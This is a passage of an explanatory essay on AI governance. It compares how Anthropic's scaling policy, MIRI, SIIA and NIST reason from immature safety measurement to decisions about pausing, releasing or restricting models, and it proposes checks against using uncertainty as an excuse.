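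The current version of the policy still allows Anthropic to pause in any circumstances, but commits it to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors. Otherwise, Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by comparing its models' risk with the risk that other companies' models already pose. If five companies have equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that its own model adds little risk to that of the other four, even if the total risk is very high. The policy partly addresses this by requiring Anthropic to acknowledge significant absolute risks. When the comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve the report.

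### When immaturity becomes an excuse

Some will suspect that people cite immature measurement to justify what they already wanted to do. People can always argue for restricting a model because tests have not shown it to be safe, or for releasing it because tests have not shown it to be dangerous. MIRI and SIIA did draw opposite conclusions from the same admission by NIST.

Both conclusions can be honest, because uncertainty should lead to different decisions when the harm from a mistake differs, as the worked example shows. Appealing to uncertainty becomes an excuse when no possible result would change the recommendation. A good check is to ask whoever made the recommendation what evidence would change it.

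All four positions do rather badly on this check. MIRI would accept a safety case but doesn't say how strong it must be. SIIA would treat a practice as more than aspirational once technical guidance existed, but doesn't say what level of marginal risk would justify a burden on developers. Anthropic recommends a "strong argument" without defining one, and NIST recommends a margin of safety without saying how large it should be. Some vagueness is unavoidable while the science is immature, but each organization could at least give a worked example with numbers, as MIRI did for its risk limit.

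A government or developer that adopts a restriction or an exemption because evidence is missing should also have to renew the decision on a set date and explain what it has learned since. Until then, the default should depend on which mistake would be worse and harder to reverse. That usually means keeping the filters on for a hosted model if they are cheap to run. It means delaying the release of a downloadable model that is far more capable than any already available. If a legal duty relies on a test nobody can yet perform, it means funding work on the test before enforcing the duty.
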